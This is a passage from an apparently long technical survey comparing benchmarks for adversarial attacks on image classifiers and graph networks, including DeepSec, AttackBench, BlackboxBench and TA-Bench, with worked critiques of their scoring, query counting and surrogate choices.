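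Two of their images, one from DeepFool and one from the basic iterative method, had ℓ₂ norms of 10.72 and 10.73 and nearly equal values for the other norms. Both detectors caught the second image and missed the first. The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict each detector's verdict from measures of the change:

| Measures used | MagNet | Feature Squeezing |
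|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ alone | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| ℓ₁ alone | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Eight image-quality measures | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| All twelve | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The quality measures beat the best single norm by at least ten points, but they beat all four norms together by only two or three. One of the most useful quality measures was mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ₂ norm divided by the number of pixel values, so it adds no information to ℓ₂ when the images are the same size. All the adversarial images came from at most 100 photographs. Unless the researchers kept every version of a photograph together when they split the data, the forest was partly tested on photographs it had been trained on.

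Its accuracy was much less consistent on attacks left out of its training. It predicted both detectors' verdicts perfectly for the basic iterative method, but was right only 40% and 32% of the time for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Puccetti and colleagues nevertheless suggested that the measures could be used to group attacks that change images in similar ways and get similar verdicts, if such groups exist, so that an evaluator could test a defence against one attack from each.

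Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), followed this up with more attacks and two networks. They grouped attacks by the measured changes, then checked whether one attack's results could predict another's success and detection. Only Boundary and HopSkipJump, two closely related decision-based attacks, were grouped together consistently on both networks. The fast gradient sign method and its iterative version formed a weaker pair. The researchers concluded that leaving attacks out puts the evaluation at risk. Their results undermine the proposal to choose representative attacks with these twelve measures, though they don't rule out a better way of grouping attacks.

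Neither study asked people what they could see. An ℓ₂ norm of 10.7 on a CIFAR-10 image means a typical change of about 0.19 per pixel value, which is large, yet both detectors missed the DeepFool image. Predicting whether a detector will flag an image is therefore different from predicting whether people will see the change.

### Fooling the measures of similarity

Learned similarity measures come closer to human judgement. LPIPS, the best known, runs both images through an image-recognition network and compares the internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. But the measure is then itself a neural network, so it can be attacked too.

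Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted versions. They kept the 12,227 sets in which everyone asked had judged the same version closer to the reference. They then altered the version that the similarity measure rated closer until the measure rated the other one closer. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 1.5% of its range. The last two columns below cover only the sets where the measure's original rating matched people's choice.

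| Measure | Agreed with people | Switched by PGD | Switched by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ distance | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG version | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS, another learned measure | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than ℓ₂ did, but was much easier to fool. DISTS, another learned measure, did well on agreement and resisted PGD, but was weak against the one-pixel attack. An attacker doesn't need access to a measure to fool it. Images built against LPIPS by combining warping with ten PGD steps reversed 7% to 35% of the correct preferences of the other measures tested.

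Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible, but didn't repeat the survey with the altered images. Their attacks also make a measure overstate a change that people can barely see. The opposite error, a low score for an obvious change, is more worrying when comparing adversarial attacks. This could happen if an attack uses LPIPS as its perturbation budget, as some do, because the search would then favour changes that LPIPS underrates. Ghildyal and Liu didn't test for this error, but their results make it plausible. An evaluator can reduce the risk by scoring the images with a measure that the attack didn't optimise, and by showing a sample of them to people.

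## Ranking white-box attacks under equal conditions

Papers that introduce an attack usually show it beating older ones. Cinà and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unfair. Researchers test attacks on different models and use different measures, such as success rate at ε = 8/255 in one paper and median distance in another. They often use reimplementations without checking them against the original code. They also give the attacks unequal amounts of computation, which favours the more demanding ones.

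Attacks given the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. Each step of PGD takes a forward pass through the model to compute the outputs and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Other attacks use extra passes for restarts or for tuning their settings. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, repeats its search to find a good weight for its penalty, and most implementations allow 10,000 steps by default.

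### DeepSec and its faults

DeepSec (2019) was an early attempt at a common test. Ling and colleagues used this software platform to run 16 attacks against 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined the code for four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

On an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, DeepSec's version of the fast gradient sign method had a success rate of 30.4%, while Carlini's version reached 66%. JSMA succeeded on 76% of images with DeepSec's code and on 95% with the official code from the CleverHans library. A ranking based on DeepSec would therefore have depended on the quality of its code as much as on the quality of the attacks.

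DeepSec also gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its fast gradient sign code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If other attacks varied as much, the gap between two equally good attacks, each run once, would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Many of the differences in DeepSec's tables could therefore be due to chance. Chance can't explain the difference between the two versions of the code, however, because 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average.

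Another problem was that DeepSec built its adversarial examples against undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. This is a transfer attack, although Ling and colleagues described the test as white-box. They also kept only the examples that had fooled the undefended network, so the number of images tested varied between attacks. Against a network with PGD adversarial training, a one-step attack towards the least likely class succeeded on 39% of 134 images (about 52), while its iterative version succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000 images (163).

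DeepSec scored each defence by averaging its results over attacks and norms, with 50% of the weight on ℓ∞, 45% on ℓ₂ and 5% on ℓ₀. A real attacker would choose whichever attack worked best, so this average doesn't measure robustness. DeepSec also reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with a budget of 0.2. This should have prompted a check of the code, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

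Carlini's critique covers only a quarter of DeepSec's attacks, and Carlini accepts that the results can still be used to study how well adversarial examples transfer. But the critique leaves little reason to use the results to rank attacks.

### Comparing whole curves

Even correct experiments can produce different rankings of the same attacks. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared the basic iterative method with MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 by plotting success rate against distance. The curves crossed near a 100% success rate, with MI-FGSM ahead before the crossing and the basic iterative method ahead after it. The best settings for an attack could also change with the budget.

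Their toolkit, Piece-wise Sampling Curving, compares attacks over a range of budgets in four steps:

1. Choose the range, such as ℓ₂ distances from 0 to 3.
2. Divide it into r parts.
3. Run each attack with several settings and keep its best result in each part.
4. Draw a curve through the r results and calculate the area under it.

The toolkit normally fits a fifth-degree polynomial. With lower degrees, some of the fitted success rates went above 100% or below 0%. The toolkit can also join the points with straight lines, which avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues recommend this when there are five parts or fewer.

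The area under the robustness curve no longer depends on a single ε, but it does depend on the range of ε. In the earlier five-image example, changing the range reverses the ranking of attacks A and B. From 0 to 3, the area is 2.4 for A and 2.8 for B, so A is better. From 0 to 7, it is 3.8 for A and 3.6 for B, so B is better.

Keeping the best of several settings also favours whoever tries the most settings, and the toolkit doesn't limit computation. Wu and colleagues defend the choice by assuming that an attacker can tune an attack for each budget. This makes sense for estimating what an attack can achieve, but a comparison is fair only if every attack gets similar tuning.

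### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, also uses the whole curve, but it limits the computation and sets the range of budgets from the results.

The software wraps the model without changing the attack's code. The wrapper counts every forward and backward pass, up to a cap of 2,000 per image, which is enough for 1,000 steps of PGD. After the cap, it returns the correct class as the prediction and zero as the gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no more useful information. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful change, which prevents silent success.

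Cinà and colleagues identify each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Other researchers can use the hashes to check that they're testing the same images, which is useful for ImageNet because most papers test on only a sample of it.

To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, AttackBench searches for the smallest budget ε at which each fixed-budget attack succeeds, using ten tries per image. It starts at a budget of 100 for ℓ₀, 10 for ℓ₁, 1 for ℓ₂ or 1/255 for ℓ∞. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that works and a smaller one that doesn't. It then uses the remaining tries to narrow the gap between them, testing the midpoint each time.

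Suppose an ℓ∞ attack can fool the model on an image only if ε is at least 5.2/255. The search fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, then succeeds at 8/255. Its six remaining tries are at 6/255, 5/255, 5.5/255, 5.25/255, 5.125/255 and 5.1875/255. The smallest successful budget is 5.25/255, which is within 1% of the true minimum.

This makes it possible to compare the two families, but they search differently. A fixed-budget attack must divide its 2,000 passes among ten budgets, which leaves about 100 steps for each, while a minimum-norm attack can spend 1,000 steps on one continuous search. The search over ε also assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would fail at every smaller one. If an attack fails at a budget by chance, the search tries only larger budgets from then on.

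### The frontier and the optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change found by any attack in the pool. These distances give the attack frontier, which is the robustness curve of an imaginary attack that always does as well as the best real one. The frontier reaches zero at a budget ε₀, the largest of these distances. AttackBench measures the area under each attack's curve from 0 to ε₀ and computes

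local optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the attack) ÷ (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the frontier)

Here ρ₀ is clean accuracy, so ρ₀ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier scores 1. The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ₀, but the accompanying text specifies clean accuracy. If the term were robust accuracy at ε₀, it would be zero for the frontier, and worse attacks would get higher scores.

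For A and B, the frontier distances on the five images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so ε₀ is 5. The model classifies all five images correctly, so ρ₀ is 1. The area under A's curve is the average of its distances, with anything above 5 counted as 5:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3.2

The area is 3.6 for B and 3.0 for the frontier. A scores (5 − 3.2) ÷ (5 − 3.0) = 0.9, and B scores (5 − 3.6) ÷ (5 − 3.0) = 0.7. Adding a sixth image that the model misclassified before any attack would not change the scores, because ρ₀ε₀ and all three areas would shrink by the same factor.

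A needed changes of 6 and 7 on the last two images, but the score counts both as 5. The score would still be 0.9 if A had failed on both images. AttackBench therefore also reports each attack's success rate without a limit on the change.

The score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Suppose attack C needs changes of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3.5 on the five images, while attack D succeeds only on image 5, with a change of 4. Adding either one to the pool changes the scores:

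| Pool | Score for A | Score for B | Score for the added attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.7 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A, B and D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding C to the pool lowers ε₀ to 3.5 and B's score from 0.7 to 0.4, although B's results have not changed. C has the lowest average distance of the three attacks, 3.1, but scores well below A because the score doesn't account for A's poor results at larger budgets.

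D lowers ε₀ to 4, which gives A a perfect score even though A didn't find the smallest change for images 4 and 5. The formula ignores images whose frontier distance equals ε₀, which is also why D scores 0 despite finding the smallest change for image 5. A's score therefore contradicts Cinà and colleagues' statement that a score of 1 requires an attack to find the smallest change for every image.

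A single hard image can have the opposite effect. If we add an image on which both A and B need a change of 50, ε₀ rises to 50. A then scores 0.983 and B scores 0.987, so the scores are almost equal and their order is reversed. A benchmark with 10,000 images may well include a few that are much harder than the rest. The scores are worth recalculating with a lower ε₀, such as the budget at which the frontier falls to 1%, to see whether the ranking depends on those few images.

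An attack's global optimality is the average of its local scores over all the models. Neither score accounts for how many passes an attack used, provided it stayed within the cap. AttackBench reports passes and running time separately.

### Which attacks came out ahead

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations on CIFAR-10, counting an attack separately for each library and norm. There were 6 for ℓ₀, 21 for ℓ₁, 42 for ℓ₂ and 33 for ℓ∞. They ran these on the full test set with five networks:

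- one with no defence
- one with certified training
- the model by Stutz and colleagues
- one with k-Winners-Take-All
- one with adversarial training and extra data

The ImageNet experiments used 5,000 images and four networks, three of them adversarially trained. They covered 35 implementations, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

These figures give 510 experiments on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, or 650 in all. Both the AAAI version of the paper and the earlier preprint state a total of 815, and neither explains the difference.

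The table shows the two attacks with the highest global optimality for each norm, as percentages:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ₁ | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ₂ | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. APGD's scores are impressive because it is a fixed-budget attack and had to divide its passes among ten budgets. No attack scored 100%, so each one missed some smaller changes that others found.

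σ-zero has the clearest lead, at more than 12 points on both datasets. Several other gaps are too small to be meaningful, especially as the tables give no variation between runs. Cinà and colleagues also report ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that processed one image at a time instead of 128. APGD then scored 98.5% and targeted APGD 97.7%, which reversed their order. PDPGD rose from 90.8% to 94.6% and overtook PGD.

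The highest-scoring attack isn't always the most practical. For ℓ₁ on ImageNet, APGD scored less than a point higher than PDPGD but took three times as long. VFGA, which stops as soon as it succeeds, was the fastest ℓ₀ attack, but its success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet.

Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use a similar method, so the gradient's size doesn't control the step size. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. The researchers conclude that reducing the step size during a run and "enhancing convergence stability" improve results.

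But they don't define or measure convergence stability, and the attacks differ in many other ways. PGD and the basic iterative method, which normally use fixed steps, still scored 93.2% and 94.6% for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. A better test would be to run the same attack with fixed and shrinking steps, using several seeds for each.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. For ℓ₁ on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its developers' code but about 26% in the ART library. ART's version still found an adversarial example for 98.8% of the images, but its changes to them were much larger than necessary.

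Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of restarts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. Each try in the search over ε is meant to use about 200 passes. With five full restarts, it could use 1,000, so the attack could reach the cap after trying only two values of ε and never test the smaller ones. The low score shows that ART's default suits this benchmark badly, but the extra restarts would help someone testing a model at a single ε with no cap.

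Restarts probably aren't the only cause, because ART's APGD scored 12% for ℓ₁ but 95.8% for ℓ₂ on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, presumably with the same number of restarts. The ℓ₁ version may also differ from the original in how it takes its steps, or the starting budget of 10 may be too far from the right answer. Running ART's code with one restart would show how much of the gap remains.

Another large gap was on ImageNet, where AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% for ℓ₂ and 97.0% for ℓ∞, and the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The original uses cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib's version uses a loss based on the raw class scores. This difference would explain the gap only if the loss mattered far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the original was among the leading attacks. The paper's table of leading attacks also contradicts these scores, since it lists the two ℓ₂ versions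 as giving similar results.

Some differences between versions of an attack affect only how much computation it needs. Certain versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack and of FAB, a minimum-norm attack by Croce and Hein, need the gradient of the difference between two class scores. They compute the two gradients separately and subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. If the number of passes is capped, these versions get fewer steps.

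Other implementations failed. The attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* needs an adversarial example to start from, and its original code crashes if it can't find one for every image in the batch. Foolbox's version had a success rate of only about 5% for ℓ₂ on the undefended network. It averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it seems to have got stuck looking for a starting point. Its last place for ℓ∞ is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm.

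Most of the leading implementations came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attacks' own developers. Anyone using another library can check its version of an attack against the leading one by running both on a few hundred images with the same number of passes and comparing the distances image by image.

### How far to trust the ranking

AttackBench runs nearly every attack with its default settings. This prevents researchers from tuning their favourite attacks, and it reflects how many people use the libraries. But a default can be a poor choice for a particular norm, model or cap. DDN's scores show how much one setting can matter. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, one of which apparently leaves out the attack's usual rounding of pixel values. Averaging the scores that Cinà and colleagues give for each CIFAR-10 network yields 92.9% for the version without rounding, which puts DDN first for ℓ₂, and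 88.5% for the other, which would put it fifth.

The small number of models is a more serious weakness, because one unusual network can decide an attack's rank. For ℓ₂, AdvLib's version of FAB scored between 86% and 98% on four of the CIFAR-10 networks but only 1.2% on the one with k-Winners-Take-All, which lowered its average to 75.4%. Without that network, its average would be 94.0%, second only to DDN at 95.3%. APGD would drop from joint first to behind DDN, FAB and two other attacks, with an average of 92.9%.

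Including k-Winners-Take-All is defensible because an evaluator testing a new defence won't know in advance whether its gradients are misleading. But one such network out of five is an arbitrary proportion. Someone who already knows what kind of model they have will find the scores for individual models more useful than the average.

The frontier on that network may also be far from the true minimum. Pintor and colleagues broke the same defence by averaging the loss over 2,000 variations of each input, so a single step of their attack would use up AttackBench's entire cap. A high score therefore means only that an attack came close to the best result in the pool, and every attack in the pool may have missed much smaller changes.

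The cap can also affect the order, because under a higher cap an attack that was still improving when it ran out of passes could overtake one that had already converged. The cap matches the 1,000 steps used in several papers on minimum-norm attacks, including the ones that introduced DDN and FMN. Developers of DDN, FMN, σ-zero and AdvLib helped write AttackBench, so they were ranking their own work under rules they had chosen. The code is public, and APGD, which other researchers developed, did about as well. Still, repeating the test with caps of 1,000 and 4,000 passes would show whether the order holds.

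Some of the published scores don't fit the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, and its ℓ₂ success rate was 5.2%. It can hardly have fooled the network on any image that the network didn't already misclassify, so its score should be close to zero, but the published score is 66.2%. The same implementation was among the leaders in the ℓ∞ test with one image at a time, so its failure here probably comes from how it handles batches. The attacks at the top of the ranking succeeded on nearly every image, so the scoring problem shouldn't affect them, but the scores of attacks with low success rates are unreliable.

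The AttackBench website has a public leaderboard. The benchmark stores the distances that each attack found, so a new attack can be added without rerunning the old ones, by updating the frontier and recalculating the scores. In a follow-up published in December 2025, Cinà and colleagues described the leaderboard as continuously updated and again named σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks. Scores are best quoted with their date, since a new attack can change the scores of all the others.

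### Similar problems with attacks on graphs

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from the nodes' features and links. An attack might add or remove a few links to change the label the network gives a chosen node. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments on such attacks and found that the set-up could change the results considerably. In their tests, the attacker knows the training data but not the model, so the attacks aren't fully white-box.

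Many earlier papers chose 40 target nodes by a standard rule: the ten that the model classified most confidently, the ten that it classified least confidently, and 20 at random. This leaves out most of the nodes with many links, which are harder to attack. On the three citation networks, the attacks changed the labels of only 5% to 28% of these well-connected nodes, even though the models had no defence. Tuning the model before attacking it also changed the success rate, by 15 points on average for one combination of attack and model.

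The ranking also depended on the type of graph. Nettack, an older attack that changes links one at a time, had an average rank of 1.6 out of seven on graphs where linked nodes tend to have the same label, but 5.5 on graphs where they tend to have different labels.

Ngo and colleagues also included a simple baseline that uses no gradients and chooses links based on the nodes' features and how many links they have. When the attacks changed the graph after training, this baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 tests on defended models. They therefore doubt how much the more complex attacks have improved. But most of those attacks were optimised against an undefended substitute model, much as in DeepSec, and may have transferred badly to the defended models. Attacks designed for each defence might have beaten the baseline more often.

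## Comparing black-box attacks, transfer attacks and attacks written by AI

AttackBench counts forward and backward passes, but a black-box attacker doesn't have the model's weights and so can't run a backward pass through it. For score-based and decision-based attacks, together known as query attacks, researchers therefore count queries to the model instead. Transfer attacks make no queries until the adversarial image is ready.

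Queries can be expensive. Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) tested it on 50 images. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, left most competing attacks out of one test because they might have cost up to $150 per image.

### Counting queries

Papers that report success rates for query attacks differ in which conditions an attack must meet to count as a success. *Back in Black* (2021) lists three: the model misclassifies the image, the attack stays within a query limit, and the change stays within ε. The condition on ε matters most for decision-based attacks, which usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. Without that condition, the starting image would already count as a success.

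With all three conditions, the success rate at a limit of B queries is

(images broken within ε in at most B queries) ÷ (images attacked)

Papers usually also report the mean or median number of queries, often counting only successful attacks. This can make a better attack look worse. Suppose two attacks, P and Q, are each allowed up to 1,000 queries per image on the same 100 images. P breaks 50 of them in 100 queries each. Q breaks the same 50 in 80 queries each, and 40 more in 600 each. Q's mean over its successful attacks is about 311 queries, compared with 100 for P, even though Q breaks more images and uses fewer queries on the ones they both break.

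| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 311 |
| Median queries, successes only | 100 | 80 |
| Mean queries on the 50 images both break | 100 | 80 |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 1,000 | 550 | 380 |

Q does better on 90 images and ties on the other ten, yet its mean query count over successes is three times as high as P's, because it includes 40 hard images that P's mean leaves out. The median ranks Q ahead here, but it can also mislead. If Q also broke the last ten images in 600 queries each, its median would rise from 80 to 340, the midpoint between 80 and 600.

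Comparing the attacks only on images that both break, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did for Square Attack, removes this bias. But it also leaves out the 40 extra images that Q breaks, which are its main advantage.

Another option is to count each failure as if it had used the full query limit. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this in its supplement, with a limit of 10,000. The mean then depends heavily on the limit. In the example, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 would change the means from 550 and 380 to 5,050 and 1,280, even if neither attack succeeded on any more images.

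The fairest way to report results is to plot the success rate against the number of queries. P's curve jumps to 50% at 100 queries, while Q's jumps to 50% at 80 and to 90% at 600, so Q's curve is never below P's. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* also calculates the area under this curve, which is 450 for P and 620 for Q. This area equals the query limit minus the mean number of queries, with failures counted at the limit, so it adds no information beyond that mean. The curve does, because it lets readers choose a limit that suits them.

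### What BlackboxBench standardises

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks into one code base. Every query attack follows the same four stages: choose a starting image, query the model, propose a change, and decide whether to keep it. The researchers ran targeted and untargeted versions under ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They tested the query attacks on six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models.

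CISA performed best among the decision-based attacks and MCG among the score-based ones, with PRGF close behind MCG. All three combine queries with information from a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect. An attacker without a suitable surrogate can't use them, so their lead comes partly from extra information. Among score-based attacks that use only the target's outputs, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter the best gradient-estimation method.

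The perturbation budget ε also affects how much a comparison can show. In one ImageNet test, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of the images at ε = 1/255. At ε = 32/255, all but one of the attacks reached 100%, so success rate could no longer distinguish between those that did.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and got similar success rates, query counts and rankings each time. Results for individual images within a class varied much more.

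BlackboxBench reports the mean and median queries for successful attacks only, so its leaderboard has the bias described above. In its results on defended models, adversarial training greatly reduced the success rate but hardly changed the number of queries, so the defence would seem to do nothing if judged by query count alone. Adding random noise to each query raised the query count much more than it reduced the success rate.

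The researchers also divide the mean number of queries by the success rate to measure how hard a model is to attack. If a single attack got P's results on one model and Q's on another, the ratio would be 200 for the first and 346 for the second, so the second would look harder to attack even though it is more vulnerable. The ratio is reliable only when the harder model has both more queries per success and fewer successes. Zheng and colleagues describe this pattern for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer networks that they found harder to attack than ResNet-50.

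### Surrogates, victims and the number of steps

A transfer attack uses the gradients of one model, the surrogate, to fool another, the victim. Its success rate therefore depends on the attack method and both models, and changing either model can change which attack looks best.

An attack can fool the surrogate more often than another attack does, yet transfer less well to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built adversarial images using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested them on 12 other models, including five with defences. The single-step fast gradient sign method fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the images, compared with 99.6% for ten steps of the basic iterative method. On the other 12 models, the average success rate was 28.7% for the single-step attack and 21.7% for the ten-step attack, because the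 iterative attack had fitted its changes too closely to the surrogate.

In BlackboxBench, most transfer attacks improved up to about 50 steps and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM and other momentum attacks did best at ten steps and got worse after that. Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to the build-up of past gradients. However, they kept the step size fixed as they added steps, whereas MI-FGSM normally shrinks it. Changing the step size brought MI-FGSM's results at 50 steps close to or above its results at ten, so the number of steps wasn't the only cause.

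In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found the opposite trend for MI-FGSM. Using five times as many steps raised the attack's success rate on an undefended ResNet-50 from 88.8% to 93.8%. Their surrogate was a wider version of the same network, so fitting the image closely to it may have reduced transfer less.

### When every attack gets the same tricks

A new transfer attack often looks good because researchers compare it with a very basic one. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with TA-Bench, an early benchmark of more than 30 methods. The benchmark used ten surrogate models, 25 victim models and 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim classified correctly. The attacks ran for 100 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

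They also gave each victim its normal preprocessing, such as resizing and cropping, which many earlier papers had left out. In one test, including it raised the victims' average accuracy under attack from 86.2% to 87.8%, so leaving it out made the attack look slightly stronger.

The researchers then looked for the best combination of general-purpose tricks. The best combination added random noise to the image, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image at random, and used a form of momentum. The table shows the victims' average accuracy across all ten surrogates when the researchers added three more specialised methods to the basic iterative method and to this combination. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

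| Method added | Basic iterative method | Combined tricks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |

NAA, ILA++ and FIA all disrupt the surrogate's intermediate layers. NAA was clearly the best addition to the basic attack, but it had no advantage when added to the combined tricks, and FIA made the combination much weaker. Comparing these methods only on the basic attack would have shown a real improvement that users of a better attack wouldn't get.

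Using more techniques didn't always make the attack stronger. Adding random rescaling to the best combination raised the attacked models' accuracy from 42.4% to 43.1%, perhaps because the altered images had become too unlike normal ones. The type of momentum hardly mattered, since the three versions tested came within 0.04 points of each other.

Some methods benefited from extra computation. Variance tuning, for example, calculates 20 gradients per step at slightly different images and uses them to adjust the attack's direction. Li and colleagues compared it with a simple attack that averaged the same number of gradients from noisy images. The simple attack did better, and similar baselines also beat two other methods, IR and TAIG. Averaging gradients may therefore explain most of these methods' gains.

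The choice of surrogate mattered too. With one method, images built on ViT-B, a vision transformer, lowered the accuracy of five convolutional networks to between 28% and 37%. Images built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lowered the accuracy of four transformers to between 37% and 48%. Older papers that used only convolutional networks could therefore have missed the attacker's best surrogate.

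### The 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 review and benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more than 100 transfer attacks. Most of the untargeted tests use a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The researchers tested each attack on the same 1,000 images and 13 models, and compared it with others of the same type.

Several newer attacks failed to beat older ones. Among attacks that change how the gradient is used, AdaMSI-FGM had an average success rate of 39.9%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, an older attack that adds variance tuning to MI-FGSM. Long and colleagues had introduced AdaMSI-FGM with a convergence proof. MEF, which looks for adversarial images in flat regions of the loss, had the highest average rate in this group, at 77.5%.

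Attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient showed a similar pattern. DEM, an early method that averages gradients over differently resized images, reached 68.1% and beat many later methods. SIA, the best untargeted transfer attack in BlackboxBench, reached 71.1% but ranked behind five others. OPS, which varies both the transformations and the perturbation, ranked first with 91.2%.

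As in the white-box comparisons, attacks that take the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. VMI-FGSM normally needs about 20 times as many gradients as AdaMSI-FGM for the same ten steps, so its lead doesn't show that it would do better if both used the same number of gradients. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses, but they leave this out of their tables. They also don't test combinations of attacks from different categories, so a method's lead might disappear once it's combined with others, as NAA's did in TA-Bench.

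Another problem with the published averages is that they include the surrogate. This makes little difference to the ranking when every attack fools the surrogate, but it can reverse the order when some don't. In the targeted tests, a simple attack on several surrogates at once averaged 26.2%, compared with 9.6% for SVRE, a more elaborate version. Almost all of the simple attack's successes were on the four models that the untargeted tests used as surrogates. On the other nine models, it averaged 0.3% and SVRE averaged 3.9%.

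The ranking of attacks can also depend on which models they target. DIM, which resizes images at random, beat TIM, which shifts them, by 71.0% to 57.9% on an undefended VGG-16. But TIM beat DIM by 32.3% to 19.9% on DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove adversarial changes. Averaging across undefended and defended models hides this reversal.

Success rates on the defended models also need to be compared with each model's error rate before the attack. Nearly every untargeted attack scored between 38% and 51% on the adversarially trained model, including attacks that barely transferred to other models. The benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, so inputs the model already misclassified probably account for much of these scores.

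### Black-box attacks on strong defences

Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's prediction, so an attack that does nothing scores zero. They tested nine transfer attacks and four query attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, with RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Two of the query attacks, BASES and TREMBA, also use surrogate models.

Many of these attacks often succeeded against an undefended ResNet-50 but rarely against an adversarially trained one. The success rate of LGV, a transfer attack that collects several versions of its surrogate during extra training, fell from about 90% to 3%. BASES fell from 81% to 3%, and TREMBA from 90% to 4%. Square Attack did best on the defended network, at 16%, so the ranking on undefended models poorly predicted the ranking on the defended one.

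Even 16% is an underestimate of how vulnerable the defended network was, because AutoAttack, which has white-box access and includes Square Attack, changed 44% of the network's predictions. Other black-box attacks might also have done better, such as MCG, which *RobustBlack* doesn't include. Zheng and colleagues reported that MCG's success rate fell by only 10% to 15% against the defences they tested, though in a different setting.

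The ranking of defences also changed. One defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one to improve clean accuracy, was among the best against AutoAttack but did worse than much simpler defences against several black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network resembled the surrogates, which would make adversarial images transfer more easily.

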